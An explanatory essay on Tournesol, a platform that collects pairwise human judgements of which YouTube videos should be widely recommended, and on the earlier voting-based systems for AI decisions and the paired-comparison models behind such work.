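# Asking citizens what recommendation algorithms should show: Tournesol and the modelling of collective moral preferences

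## Why ask people what an algorithm should recommend

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the content a person sees, such as the posts in a social media feed, the videos on YouTube's home page, or the next video to autoplay. Most large platforms' recommender systems rely mainly on predictions of engagement, meaning observed behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes and shares.

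Volunteers on Tournesol, an open-source platform run by a Swiss non-profit association, compare two YouTube videos and say which one deserves to be recommended more widely. The platform turns their answers into public scores. Lê Nguyên Hoang, a computer scientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) who also makes science videos, told VentureBeat that he and a few friends spent a year building it in their spare time before founding the association in April 2021.

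### What a feed optimises

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest large platform to examine, because the company has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release from the finished timeline back to its inputs. When someone opens the "For You" feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, both from accounts the person follows and from others. Machine-learning models predict how the person will engage with each post. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe, and a last stage adds advertisements.

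Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, set out the arithmetic of the ranking step. For every post the model estimates the probability of each kind of reaction. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + (weight of a retweet × chance of a retweet) + (weight of a like × chance of a like) + …

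In the version of its recommendation algorithm that X published in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose one post has a 2% chance of a reply, 5% of a retweet and 20% of a like, giving it a weighted score of 0.42. A second post with chances of 0.5%, 10% and 40% scores about 0.37, so it ranks lower. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the reply to 5.0. If the other two weights stay the same, the first post's score drops to 0.25 and the second's to about 0.33, so the second post now ranks higher even though neither the posts nor the readers have changed.

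The predicted probabilities are forecasts that data can show to be wrong, but Li and Gao describe the weights as the platform's judgement about what each reaction is worth. Outsiders can see only part of that judgement. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where the live system depends on a model, service, list or setting that is missing from the public code.

Other companies work in broadly the same way. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. It reports that the core of a ranking algorithm is typically a weighted sum of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

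Platforms have good commercial reasons to build feeds on behavioural data. The data are plentiful and require no effort from users, and the resulting feeds keep people coming back. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. These figures probably overstate the effect of ranking by engagement somewhat, since the normal feeds also took content quality into account.

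### Why behaviour is an imperfect sign

Ranking by behaviour assumes that people's choices show what they want, which economists call revealed preference. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) dispute this assumption with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps without thinking. A host who concludes that the guest loves crisps will refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping that someone moves it out of reach. The same inference would probably have been right for a bowl of salad.

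Their model treats the user as two selves. The reflective self wants a certain number of items and has other uses for its time. The impulsive self goes on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, whether or not the reflective self has had enough.

As a made-up example, suppose the reflective self wants ten videos on average and gets 1.5 units of value from each, while every video watched, wanted or not, takes up time worth 1 unit. With no impulsive self, the visit lasts ten videos and leaves the user 5 units better off. Now give each video an 80% chance of hooking the impulsive self. After having had enough, the user watches an average of four more videos before one fails to hook them (0.8 ÷ 0.2). The session grows to fourteen videos and the net gain shrinks to 1 unit. At 90%, the average overrun is nine videos, and the visit leaves the user 4 units worse off. A user who foresees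 this stops visiting. Until then, a platform that measured session length would have seen steady improvement.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform sincerely wants to make its users happy, so the problem comes from reading session length as satisfaction, not from greed. Their theoretical result establishes that engagement and welfare can diverge, although the two rise together in the model for some kinds of content. They also assume that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that should count, which not everyone will accept.

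In a 2021 account of its recommender, YouTube says it realised in 2011 that a click did not mean a person had watched the video. A tennis fan, for example, might click through several clips of people talking about a match before finding the match itself. The company added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. But people also stay up late watching videos they later regret, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people answer, so a model predicts the ratings everyone else would have given.

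Even then, YouTube did not want to base every recommendation on viewers' answers. It notes that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but that this is no reason to recommend it.

### Three questions

The flat-Earth case shows that at least three questions are in play, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- What will I click?
- What do I want to see?
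- What ought the system to show widely?

Consider two explainers on climate change, both accurate. One is a forty-minute lecture in which a climate scientist goes through how researchers estimate future warming and where the estimates are shaky. The other is an eight-minute animation, lively and a little alarming, which gets the main point right and leaves out most of the uncertainty. (Both are imaginary.)

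A viewer clicks on the animation late in the evening. When asked what she wants in her feed, she chooses the lecture, because she already knows the basics and would like to understand the estimates. When asked which of the two YouTube should recommend to millions of people, she chooses the animation, because she thinks most of them would give up on the lecture after five minutes. Her three choices are consistent, since the first is a fact about her behaviour, the second a wish about her own viewing, and the third a view about what is good for other people. "Moral preference" here means the third kind: a person's judgement of what ought to be recommended to people at large. Tournesol asks its contributors for this judgement. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, the platform's founding paper, made "should be largely recommended" the only criterion that contributors see by default.

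Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters outside invented examples. Several participants in the workshop behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues had often found significant differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?". The paper also cites a 2020 internal Facebook analysis in which users called posts with very high reach, especially the top one or two per cent, "good for the world" less often than average and "bad for the world" more often.

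Better use of engagement data can improve recommendations, but it can't answer the third question on its own. Li and Gao tested 2,083 ways of weighting engagement in a simulation of X built on posts about the 2024 US election. The weightings were meant to close the gap between posts linking to low-credibility sites and posts linking to reputable ones, but about three quarters of them widened it. A rule that held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotations did better. At its middling settings, it cut the low-credibility posts' share of exposure by 5 to 8%. But to know that the rule had helped, Li and Gao needed credibility labels for the sites, which clicks can't provide and someone had to judge.

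At YouTube, that somebody is the company and the people it appoints. Human evaluators, working from public guidelines, assess whether videos are "authoritative" or "borderline", with help from experts such as doctors on medical topics, and YouTube trains models to extend their judgments to the whole site. YouTube already has an answer to the third question, at least for news and science, and Tournesol proposes to change who gives it.

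### Getting judgements and combining them

Letting the public say what an algorithm should recommend involves two tasks. Elicitation means getting judgements from people, which requires choosing the question, the form of the answer and the people to ask. Aggregation means combining conflicting judgements into one result.

Hoang and colleagues thought many contributors would judge videos without considering the side effects of promoting them at scale. They distinguished these instinctive preferences from "volitions", what a person would prefer to prefer on reflection. This makes elicitation harder, because people may not have a considered opinion about every video, and what they say should be recommended can be as thoughtless as what they click on.

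Platform surveys and volunteer projects also differ in who answers. A platform can survey a random sample of its users, which Cunningham and colleagues count as an advantage over engagement data, where a small minority of users often produces most of the activity. Tournesol relies on volunteers, who select themselves. VentureBeat raised the worry that people with a cause would be the keenest to sign up, and Hoang and colleagues themselves expected young, technology-minded men to be overrepresented. This seems a familiar drawback of relying on volunteers, and Tournesol accepts it in order to collect judgments that engagement data cannot provide.

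Aggregation is also hard because people can disagree even after careful thought. Suppose a physics teacher thinks the lecture should go out widely, because a public that never hears about uncertainty will feel cheated when a forecast is wrong. A youth worker prefers the animation, because the teenagers he knows will watch it. Both have thought about it, and asking them again won't resolve the disagreement. Anyone designing a rule to combine their answers into one ranking has to decide whether a strong opinion counts for more than a mild one, and whether someone who has judged five hundred videos outweighs someone who has judged five. They also have to decide how to handle a campaign group that opens a thousand accounts.

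The rule for combining people's answers can affect what they answer. If it rewards exaggeration, people who understand it will exaggerate, and their answers will no longer reflect what they think.

### From comparisons to scores

If people judge videos by choosing between two at a time, a ranking still needs a score for each video. Nobody can compare every pair, so a model has to infer the missing comparisons. A later revision of *Solidago* (2022), a paper on Tournesol's scoring software, reports over 35,000 videos and over 190,000 comparisons. That many videos make about 612 million possible pairs, so contributors had compared roughly one pair in 3,200 at most.

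The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023), a paper on the theory behind Tournesol's method, traces it to work by Zermelo in 1929 and by Bradley and Terry in 1952, and notes that the same ideas lie at the root of the Elo ratings used in chess. The model gives every item a score and assumes that the chance of one item winning a comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores:

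P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score a − score b)))

Here exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the probability that a comparison favours the lecture is one half. If the lecture scores 1 point more than the animation, the probability is about 0.73, or odds of roughly 2.7 to 1. Scores of 1 and 0 give the same prediction as scores of 8 and 7, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score.

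The software starts from the answers and computes the scores that would have made them most likely. This lets it score many videos from a few comparisons. If the lecture comes out 1 point above the animation, and the animation 1 point above a third video, the model puts the lecture 2 points above the third, even if no one has compared them. This method assumes that all the videos lie on a single scale, from less to more recommendable. If a contributor prefers the lecture to the animation, the animation to the third video, and the third video to the lecture, no scores can fit all three answers, and the model can only treat one or more of them as noise.

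That treatment becomes a problem when the answers come from different people. If 73 out of 100 comparisons favour the lecture over the animation, the formula gives a difference of about 1 point. The result is the same whether one undecided person made all 100 comparisons on different days or 100 people with firm views made one each. In the first case the model averages out one person's hesitation, but in the second, 27 people will go on disagreeing with the result. Tournesol distinguishes these cases by giving each video an individual score for every contributor who has judged it and a global score that combines them.

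## Voting on machine decisions before Tournesol, to 2019

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone tried to measure how serious people think different crimes are, and met the same difficulty of deriving a single scale from many people's answers. He paired each of nineteen offences, from vagrancy to homicide, with every other, making 171 pairs. He asked 266 University of Chicago students to underline the more serious offence in each pair, guessing if they had to.

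Thurstone used the size of a majority to measure how far apart two crimes are in seriousness. If 90% of the judges call crime A worse than crime B, but only 55% call B worse than C, then A and B are further apart than B and C. He assumed that the apparent seriousness of a crime varies around an average from one judgement to the next, following the bell-shaped normal curve. A 90% majority then corresponds to a gap of 1.28 standard deviations, and a 55% majority to a gap of 0.13. For each offence he added up the gaps between it and all the others, and he set the least serious, vagrancy, at zero. The Bradley-Terry model works in much the same way with a slightly different curve.

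Thurstone checked the finished scale by using it to predict the students' answers. It predicted that 83% would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% had. Many other predictions were even closer, though a few were off by eight or nine points. At the top of the scale, rape ranked above homicide once he took comparisons with other offences into account, even though 56% of the students had called homicide worse when comparing the two directly. Thurstone thought this might be due to unreliable data, but it shows that a scale can rank two items in the opposite order from most people who compared them.

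He had developed the mathematics for one person judging the same pairs hundreds of times, but he applied it to one set of answers from each of 266 people, which he called "a weak point in the argument". He also warned that he was measuring the group's judgement of seriousness, which might be quite wrong by an objective standard.

### A vote over car crashes

Ninety years later, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposed that machines should act on answers of this kind. *Solidago* lists this system as a forerunner of Tournesol's, along with one for distributing food and one for allocating kidneys.

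Their data came from Moral Machine, a website on which visitors judge imaginary accidents. In each one, the brakes of a driverless car fail, and the visitor chooses which of two groups the car should kill. A session has 13 dilemmas. The researchers had 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, or about 14 per person.

They described every outcome with 23 numbers. Twenty of these count the characters of each type, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs, and another gives the total. The remaining two record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. For each voter, the software finds the weights on these features that make the voter's answers most likely. The score of an outcome is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight, and the chance that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

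P(x preferred to z) = Φ(score x − score z)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a value. This is Thurstone's model, except that the scores now come from features. Suppose a voter's weights are −0.5 for each adult killed, −0.8 for each child and −0.1 for each dog (these figures are made up). Killing two adults scores −1.0, and killing a child and a dog scores −0.9, so the voter is close to undecided and chooses to spare the adults 54% of the time. With a second child in the other group, that outcome falls to −1.7 and the voter spares the children 76% of the time. The model can therefore judge crashes that the voter has never seen.

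A car with failing brakes has no time to run 1.3 million models, so the researchers averaged everyone's weights into a single summary model in advance. The car would choose the outcome that scores highest under that model, but only if every technical way of avoiding the accident had failed and the law did not settle the choice.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, if the summary model describes the population correctly, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. Any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking will put the highest-scoring outcome first or tied for first. This is convenient because well-known voting rules often pick different winners.

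But averaging resolves most of the disagreement before any such rule applies. Suppose 60 voters put one outcome 2 points ahead of another, while 40 voters put it 4 points behind. The first outcome would win a vote by about 59 to 41, but it loses by 0.4 points in the average because the 40 voters' margins are larger.

To see how often this happens, the researchers compared the summary model's choice with the winner of a simulated election, for which they drew voters at random and a ranking from each voter's model. Over 3,000 test cases, the two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten, so the averaging loses little on these data. This comparison doesn't test whether the individual models are right, since nobody knows how 1.3 million people would really have voted on those cases.

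A separate simulation, using invented voters whose true preferences were known, gives some reason for doubt. The learned models picked the correct group winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% with 100. The real voters had supplied about 14 each. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that this may be too few, and point to later work that improved predictions by assuming voters resemble one another. They also doubt their list of features, which includes a victim's gender and profession but leaves out how likely each person is to die.

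### Sharing out food in Pittsburgh

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) applied the approach to a real organisation, the Pittsburgh non-profit 412 Food Rescue. It takes calls from shops and other donors with surplus food, picks a charity to receive each donation, and finds a volunteer to drive it there. Its dispatchers each handled over 100 donations on a busy day and often chose charities for convenience, so 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. Sending food where the need was greatest would be fairer but could mean longer drives, and the staff were unsure how to balance the two.

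Over a year, the researchers worked with 23 participants (one of them a couple): three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Each began by answering 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented charities should get a donation. The charities differed in eight respects, including travel time, the poverty rate among the people served and the time since their last donation. The software learned a set of weights for each participant from these answers, using the same kind of model as Noothigattu and colleagues.

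Participants could then write their own rule, giving points to each factor by hand. Those who completed the study compared the two models without knowing which was which, and kept the one that better represented their beliefs. Ten of the fifteen chose the model learned from comparisons. *WeBuildAI* reports that, on 50 new answers from each of fourteen participants, the learned models were right 83% of the time on average and the hand-written rules 78%. One volunteer's learned model was right only 56% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

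For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible charities, and the software combines the rankings with the Borda rule. Under this rule, with three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Suppose five people are choosing between a shelter, a food pantry and an after-school club. Three of them rank the shelter first, the pantry second and the club last. The other two prefer the pantry, then the shelter, then the club. The shelter wins by 8 points to 7. But if the two pantry supporters pretend to think the shelter the worst of the three, the pantry wins:

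| | Shelter | Food pantry | After-school club |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five rank honestly | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Two people falsely put the shelter last | 6 | 7 | 2 |

*WeBuildAI* plays down this danger because a participant's model votes on many future donations that nobody can foresee. A charity that distorted its answers to win one donation might lose others. That seems plausible for 23 people and a steady stream of deliveries, though the researchers wanted to test it in the field.

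Each vote's weight depended on the voter's role. All but one of the participants who gave a view thought it should, and on average they assigned 46% of the influence to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. When each group's share is divided among its members, one employee has about as much influence as five representatives of recipient organisations.

The researchers ran the resulting algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers' choices. The dispatchers had sent about 5% of the donations to the half of the charities that received least, and the algorithm would have sent that half about 20%. Under the algorithm, the median poverty rate in the areas receiving food rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median driving distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

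These results are good, but they come from a replay of old records and don't isolate the effect of the voting. A formula written by the staff alone might have improved on the dispatchers just as much, because the dispatchers tended to remember the charities they had served recently. Choosing charities at random spread the donations more evenly than the voting or the dispatchers did, but took no account of need.

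The interviews are better evidence of how participation affected people. Participants said that taking part made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust in the organisation. Eight came to view 412 Food Rescue more favourably, some because they had felt how hard the decisions were. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned that many gave equal weight to need. One volunteer, however, trusted the organisation less after seeing that the employees' models gave little weight to poverty and food access, although she still called the algorithm fair. Nearly everyone was glad that a human dispatcher would make the final choice from the algorithm's suggestions. These findings come from a small group who had volunteered for the study and spent hours with the researchers.

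### Breaking ties between kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Freedman and colleagues, in work first presented in 2018 and published at greater length in 2020, used public judgements to choose between equally large sets of swaps. As Noothigattu and colleagues describe the design, 289 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, compared eight simplified types of patient, and the researchers converted the answers into a weight for each type. The algorithm finds every set of swaps that matches the largest possible number of patients, then picks the set whose patients have the highest total weight. The judgements can therefore change who gets a kidney without reducing the number of people who get one. Noothigattu and colleagues call this a compelling proof of concept, but they object to adding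 up the weights. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the young patient gets nine times the weight. That doesn't mean people think treating her does nine times as much good, because those who think her claim only slightly stronger would also choose her.

### Three choices for the designer

The designers of all three systems had to make decisions that they could not leave to the vote. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, groups such decisions under three headings: standing, or whose views count; measurement, or how to identify those views; and aggregation, or how to combine them. He argues that society has no single collective view, because different answers to these questions produce different ones. Designers must also settle these questions at the start, because even a vote on who may vote needs an initial list of voters.

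Baum illustrates standing, the question of whose views count, with a driverless car that learns how fast to go from its passengers. They benefit from speed, while everyone else has to live with the extra energy use and pollution. In Pittsburgh, the people who ate the donated food similarly had no vote. 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, and Lee and colleagues relied on the charities' staff to speak for them. Participants in the kidney study were online workers, who may have had no experience of kidney disease. Baum says designers can also easily leave out children and future generations.

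Measurement affected the answers in the food study. One employee gave most weight to travel time when she chose between pairs of charities, because the questions reminded her of her daily work. When she wrote a rule by hand, she gave priority to income and poverty. *WeBuildAI* suggests that writing rules may bring out people's ideals, while comparisons bring out the practical constraints they work under. She eventually kept the model built from her comparisons, on the grounds that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. A recipient organisation's manager went the other way. His learned model predicted 90% of his answers and his own rule only 76%, but he kept the rule, because he thought policy should come from principles and did not trust his case-by-case choices. So a model can be very good at predicting someone's answers and still not be the one that he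 wants to speak for him. (Whether people even give the same answer twice is a further problem.)

The Pittsburgh researchers could have given every person one equal vote, or every group an equal share, and the balance between need and distance might have come out differently. They asked participants to set the weights, which made that decision more open, but they still had to decide whom to ask and then average the answers.

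### From opinion to obligation

Even if the designers handle all three choices well, the result is a summary of what people think, and people can be wrong. Noothigattu and colleagues claim that their system can arguably make "credible" decisions about crashes. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that a credible decision need not be an ethical one, and gives the example of race. Moral Machine describes its characters by sex, age, fitness and profession, but not by race or ethnicity. Leaving these out was an ethical choice that the designers made, not the voters. On this argument, the resulting values don't accurately reflect the culture and aren't grounded in ethics.

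The "utility" in the voting model is a number chosen to fit a voter's answers. It measures how strongly that voter leans towards saving the doctor, which is different from the good that comes of saving her. A car that maximises this number therefore doesn't necessarily act rightly by the standard of classical utilitarianism, which holds that the right act produces the greatest total net expected utility.

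*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points to a change of purpose. Edmond Awad, one of the researchers behind Moral Machine, had described the experiment as purely descriptive, yet he and two colleagues from it also co-wrote the proposal to automate decisions with its data. Noothigattu and colleagues say openly that their work began with the realisation that the data could be used both to describe preferences and to automate decisions. But the second use requires the premise that a car ought to do what respondents prefer, which no number of comparisons can establish. The same problem arises when researchers use moral dilemmas to test whether a machine behaves ethically. If the correct answers come from a poll, a high score shows only that the machine agrees with the poll.

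In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation, which combines moral considerations, from social aggregation, which combines different people's judgements. The physics teacher does the first when she weighs a climate lecture's honesty about uncertainty against the number of people who will sit through it. Software does the second when it combines her verdict with the youth worker's. Even perfect social aggregation won't correct a voter who weighed the considerations badly.

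Defenders of voting start from the fact that people disagree but decisions still have to be made. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that philosophers have argued over ethical principles for centuries without producing a set that anyone could program into a car. They would add principles or laws as people come to agree on them, and use the vote where these give no answer. Seth Baum describes the procedural argument behind this position, which is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them and that programmers have no special right to impose their own ethics on everyone else. He thinks the argument's force is severely limited.

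Baum separates the procedural argument from the claim that crowds are wise. Claiming that many people reach better moral decisions than one person requires a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd, and the procedural argument was attractive because it avoided such a standard. Noothigattu and colleagues use both ideas. They turn to voting because no agreed principles exist, but they also cite with approval the hope that aggregation will cancel out individual moral mistakes. If individuals can be mistaken, however, there must be a standard by which the crowd as a whole could be mistaken too.

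The procedural argument is stronger for the food service than for the car. In Pittsburgh, many of the people who would live with the rule helped to make it, could see one another's models, and knew that a dispatcher could overrule the result. Visitors to a website about hypothetical crashes poorly represent everyone who crosses a road. Even in Pittsburgh, the procedure needs outside limits. *WeBuildAI* notes that some participants may hold socially unacceptable opinions and suggests restricting the vote to views compatible with principles that everyone can accept, but someone must then decide what those principles are.

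### What changes for online content

The Moral Machine data represents each crash as a list of 23 numbers, and the food study represents each charity as a list of eight. Once the software has learned how much weight a person gives each number, it can rank options that the person has never seen. Nobody has a comparable list for videos. Length, topic and channel don't settle whether an explainer on climate change deserves a wide audience, so Tournesol's individual scores are mostly limited to videos that the contributor has compared. The Borda rule, as Lee and colleagues use it, needs a complete ranking from every voter. A model can easily produce one for 380 charities, but not for millions of videos when each person has judged a few dozen.

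*Solidago* notes that the three earlier systems worked with a predefined list of participants, whereas Tournesol lets newcomers join, which exposes it to fake accounts.

Tournesol's contributors also have more to gain from cheating. A visitor to Moral Machine had no reason to expect that an answer would steer a real car, and a charity in Pittsburgh could not know which donations its model would decide. But the owner of a YouTube channel knows which video he wants to promote and can compare it favourably with others. Checking identities would not remove every threat. Seth Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that someone could bias such a system by manipulating the collective values it is designed to follow.

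## What Tournesol asks its contributors, from 2020

A Tournesol contributor picks two videos she has seen and moves a slider towards the one she thinks should be recommended more widely. In 2021 the slider ran from 0 (the left-hand video was far better) to 100 (the right-hand video was far better), and 50 meant that both should be recommended about equally. Tournesol later changed the scale to run from −10 to 10, with 0 for a tie.

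The slider records how big a contributor thinks the difference is, and a separate, optional setting records how sure she is, from 0 to 3. If the lecture on climate change is on the left and the animation on the right, a slider at 65 with a confidence of 3 means she is certain that the animation deserves slightly more exposure, while 100 with a confidence of 1 means she suspects that it deserves far more. A confidence of 0 has the same effect as skipping the question. The team also considered asking anyone who claimed the highest confidence for a written explanation that others could dispute.

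Contributors decide for each video whether their judgements of it are public. Hoang and colleagues explain that a comparison is public only if the contributor has marked both videos as public. If she marks a film about her government as private, all her comparisons involving it stay on Tournesol's server, including those with harmless cookery videos. Tournesol offers this option because social or political pressure can make some opinions dangerous to publish. Private judgements still affect the global scores, so the public dataset contains only part of the evidence behind those scores.

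Tournesol also invites people to give their degrees, areas of expertise and demographic details, publicly or privately. In 2021 it recorded how long they took to answer and how they moved the slider. Hoang and colleagues hoped this data would help separate considered judgements from hasty ones, although a slow answer can also come from someone who has stepped away from the screen.

Contributors can start much of this from YouTube, through a browser extension. According to its page in Mozilla's add-on store, the extension puts Tournesol's recommendations on YouTube's home page, even for people without a Tournesol account. Those with an account can compare videos they have just watched, save others for later, or import their YouTube history.

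Contributors can't see how others have voted while they compare two videos. VentureBeat described the danger of a snowball effect, citing research in which a single extra upvote on a comment led more people to vote for it. Hiding the votes only partly prevents this, because the 2021 extension displayed a video's global score beside the likes on its YouTube page, so a contributor could easily know what others thought before opening the comparison page. The extension may also concentrate attention on videos that already score well by recommending them, since people can only compare what they have watched.

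### Ten criteria, one of them by default

The question about wide recommendation is one of ten that contributors could answer in 2021. Hoang and colleagues defined the others as follows:

| Criterion | What a high score should mean |
|---|---|
| Should be largely recommended | The overall verdict, and the only criterion shown by default |
| Reliable and not misleading | Nearly all viewers end up with a more accurate picture of the world, despite their biases |
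| Important and actionable | The arguments concern something with major consequences, and the video offers plans that could have a large effect |
| Engaging and thought-provoking | A large audience pays attention and becomes curious or questions its beliefs |
| Encourages better habits | Viewers feel motivated to improve themselves |
| Clear and pedagogical | Viewers understand everything that leads to the conclusion |
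| Layman-friendly | A very large audience can follow it |
| Diversity and inclusion | The video celebrates diversity and appeals to minority groups |
| Resilience to backfiring risks | All sorts of viewers can see it with little risk of misunderstanding |
| Entertaining and relaxing | Viewers enjoy it and unwind |

The team chose to show only the overall verdict at first because a recommender system ultimately needs that judgement, and because they worried that ten complicated questions would overwhelm newcomers. But they also expected a combination of many criteria to give a more reliable answer than one alone. The default therefore gives up some detail in the hope of getting more answers, which is probably sensible for a platform short of volunteers.

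The criteria's definitions are more demanding than their names. A lecture can be accurate in every sentence and still do badly on "reliable and not misleading" if most viewers would take away the wrong message. Several criteria also require contributors to make predictions about other people, such as whether a very large audience could follow the video, and a contributor can be wrong about that in a way she can't be about her own taste. Hoang and colleagues did not expect most people to read the definitions closely, so anyone using the data should probably assume that contributors answered based on the criterion's name.

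People looking for something to watch can decide how much each criterion matters to them. Tournesol sorts the videos by a weighted sum of their scores, using weights that the user has chosen. Take the lecture, the animation and a lively clip that gets the science wrong, with invented scores on two criteria:

| | Lecture | Animation | Misleading clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 60 | 40 | −20 |
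| Layman-friendly | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Total, equal weights | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| Total, reliability counts three times | 190 | 170 | 30 |
| Total, layman-friendliness counts twice | 80 | 140 | 160 |

Each set of weights puts a different video first, and the last one rewards the clip for explaining a falsehood very accessibly. A weighted sum always allows a high score on one criterion to make up for a low score on another. Hoang and colleagues recognised this problem. They thought a reasonably reliable video was vastly better than a misleading one, but an extremely reliable video was not vastly better than a reasonably reliable one. A formula that reflected this view would penalise unreliability heavily and give little credit for reliability beyond a certain point. They left the choice of formula to later research, and planned to look for one by checking which combination of the nine optional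 criteria best matched contributors' overall verdicts.

### Why comparisons and not marks

Tournesol doesn't ask for a mark out of ten or use a Likert scale, on which people choose from a fixed set of answers ranging from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Hoang and colleagues worried that contributors would overuse the ends of such a scale. If every good video gets full marks, the scores don't show which is best, and the order of the top videos is what matters most for recommendations.

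They also worried that the same mark would mean different things to different people. In their example, a maths video whose reviewers are all extremely rigorous could get a lower reliability score than a video on another subject with easygoing reviewers, even if the maths video is more reliable. Suppose a strict reviewer gives two videos 4 and 5 out of ten, while a lenient one gives them 8 and 9. Their marks are far apart, but if asked to compare the videos, both would say the second is slightly better.

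Comparisons don't remove the problem entirely, because people also use sliders differently. Hoang and colleagues plotted the answers of two contributors who had judged similar videos. One stayed close to the middle of the slider, while the other often went towards the ends. The researchers attributed the gap between their scores to style rather than disagreement. A yes-or-no choice would have avoided this, but it wouldn't have distinguished a narrow preference from an overwhelming one.

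A comparison also loses some information that a mark contains. If someone says that one of two harmful videos is less bad, Tournesol can't infer from that answer that neither should be recommended. It can learn this only if people also compare the two with better videos. Judging two videos also takes more effort than clicking on a star, though *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the effort may produce more thoughtful answers.

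### The data in May 2021

Hoang and colleagues published a first analysis of the data at the end of May 2021. A few contributors had supplied most of the judgements, and most contributors had supplied very few. The scoring method limits how far any one person can move a video's score, but it can't limit how much a busy contributor influences which videos enter the database.

The researchers drew the database as a network, linking two videos if anyone had compared them. The network had a dense centre, but many videos had only weak links to the rest. Weak links matter because the scores are only relative. If contributors had compared fifty physics videos with one another and fifty history videos with one another, but never a physics video with a history video, the software could rank the videos within each group but would have no basis for ranking the best physics video against the worst history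 video. A single comparison between the groups would determine how all hundred videos ranked together, so if that comparison was careless, every physics video would be misplaced relative to the history videos.

To strengthen such links, Tournesol would like people to compare videos from different parts of the network. But people can most easily compare videos they have just seen, which are often on similar subjects. Hoang and colleagues listed how to choose which pairs to suggest as an open problem.

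Most of the ten criteria were only weakly correlated, which suggests that contributors weren't just giving videos they liked high marks for everything. But videos that scored well on reliability also tended to score well on clarity and resilience to backfiring, and scores for importance were correlated with scores for encouraging better habits. A shorter list of criteria might have collected nearly the same information with less work for contributors.

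The correlations were weaker among the top 10% of videos. Hoang and colleagues expected this from Berkson's paradox, a statistical effect of selecting items by their total score. If a video needs a high overall score to reach the top group, one that is weak on clarity must make up for it elsewhere, perhaps by being exceptionally reliable. Clarity and reliability then seem less correlated within the group than among videos in general.

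More than 50 videos were "Pareto-optimal", meaning that no other video in the database beat them on all ten criteria. For example, the lecture is more reliable and the animation is easier to follow, so neither beats the other on everything. Pareto-optimality is not a very exclusive distinction when there are ten criteria. If the criteria were completely unrelated, one video would beat another on all ten only about once in 1,024 comparisons (½ multiplied by itself ten times). Hoang and colleagues took the large number of Pareto-optimal videos as a reason to let users set their own weights, since no single video is best for people who care about different things.

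### Over 10,000 users, and thin coverage

By 2024, Tournesol had over 10,000 active users, 190,000 comparisons and 35,000 videos. That is an average of about 19 comparisons per user and, since each comparison involves two videos, about 11 per video. Both figures vary widely, because a few users make most of the comparisons and most comparisons involve popular videos.

Posts on *Tournesol (English)*, a discussion group run by users of the platform, give some idea of how much the number of comparisons varies between videos. The platform had 11,683 English-language videos in September 2024, by the group's count. The video ranked 12th at the time had 155 comparisons from 51 contributors. Another had reached 163rd place with 16 comparisons from 8 contributors, above a video with 136 comparisons from 47. The user who opened the group had made about 500 comparisons of some 200 videos. Nobody else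 had compared around half of those videos, so the collective judgement of them was one person's opinion.

Tournesol is particularly weak on new videos. In most of the weeks that *Tournesol (English)* reported on, contributors judged between 6 and 29 new English videos. In several of those weeks, no new video had enough comparisons to be recommended, so the group promoted an older one instead. People upload around 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and contributors can't keep up with that by hand. The delay also makes some videos less useful, since a fact-check of a new rumour is of little use if it takes a month to collect enough comparisons.

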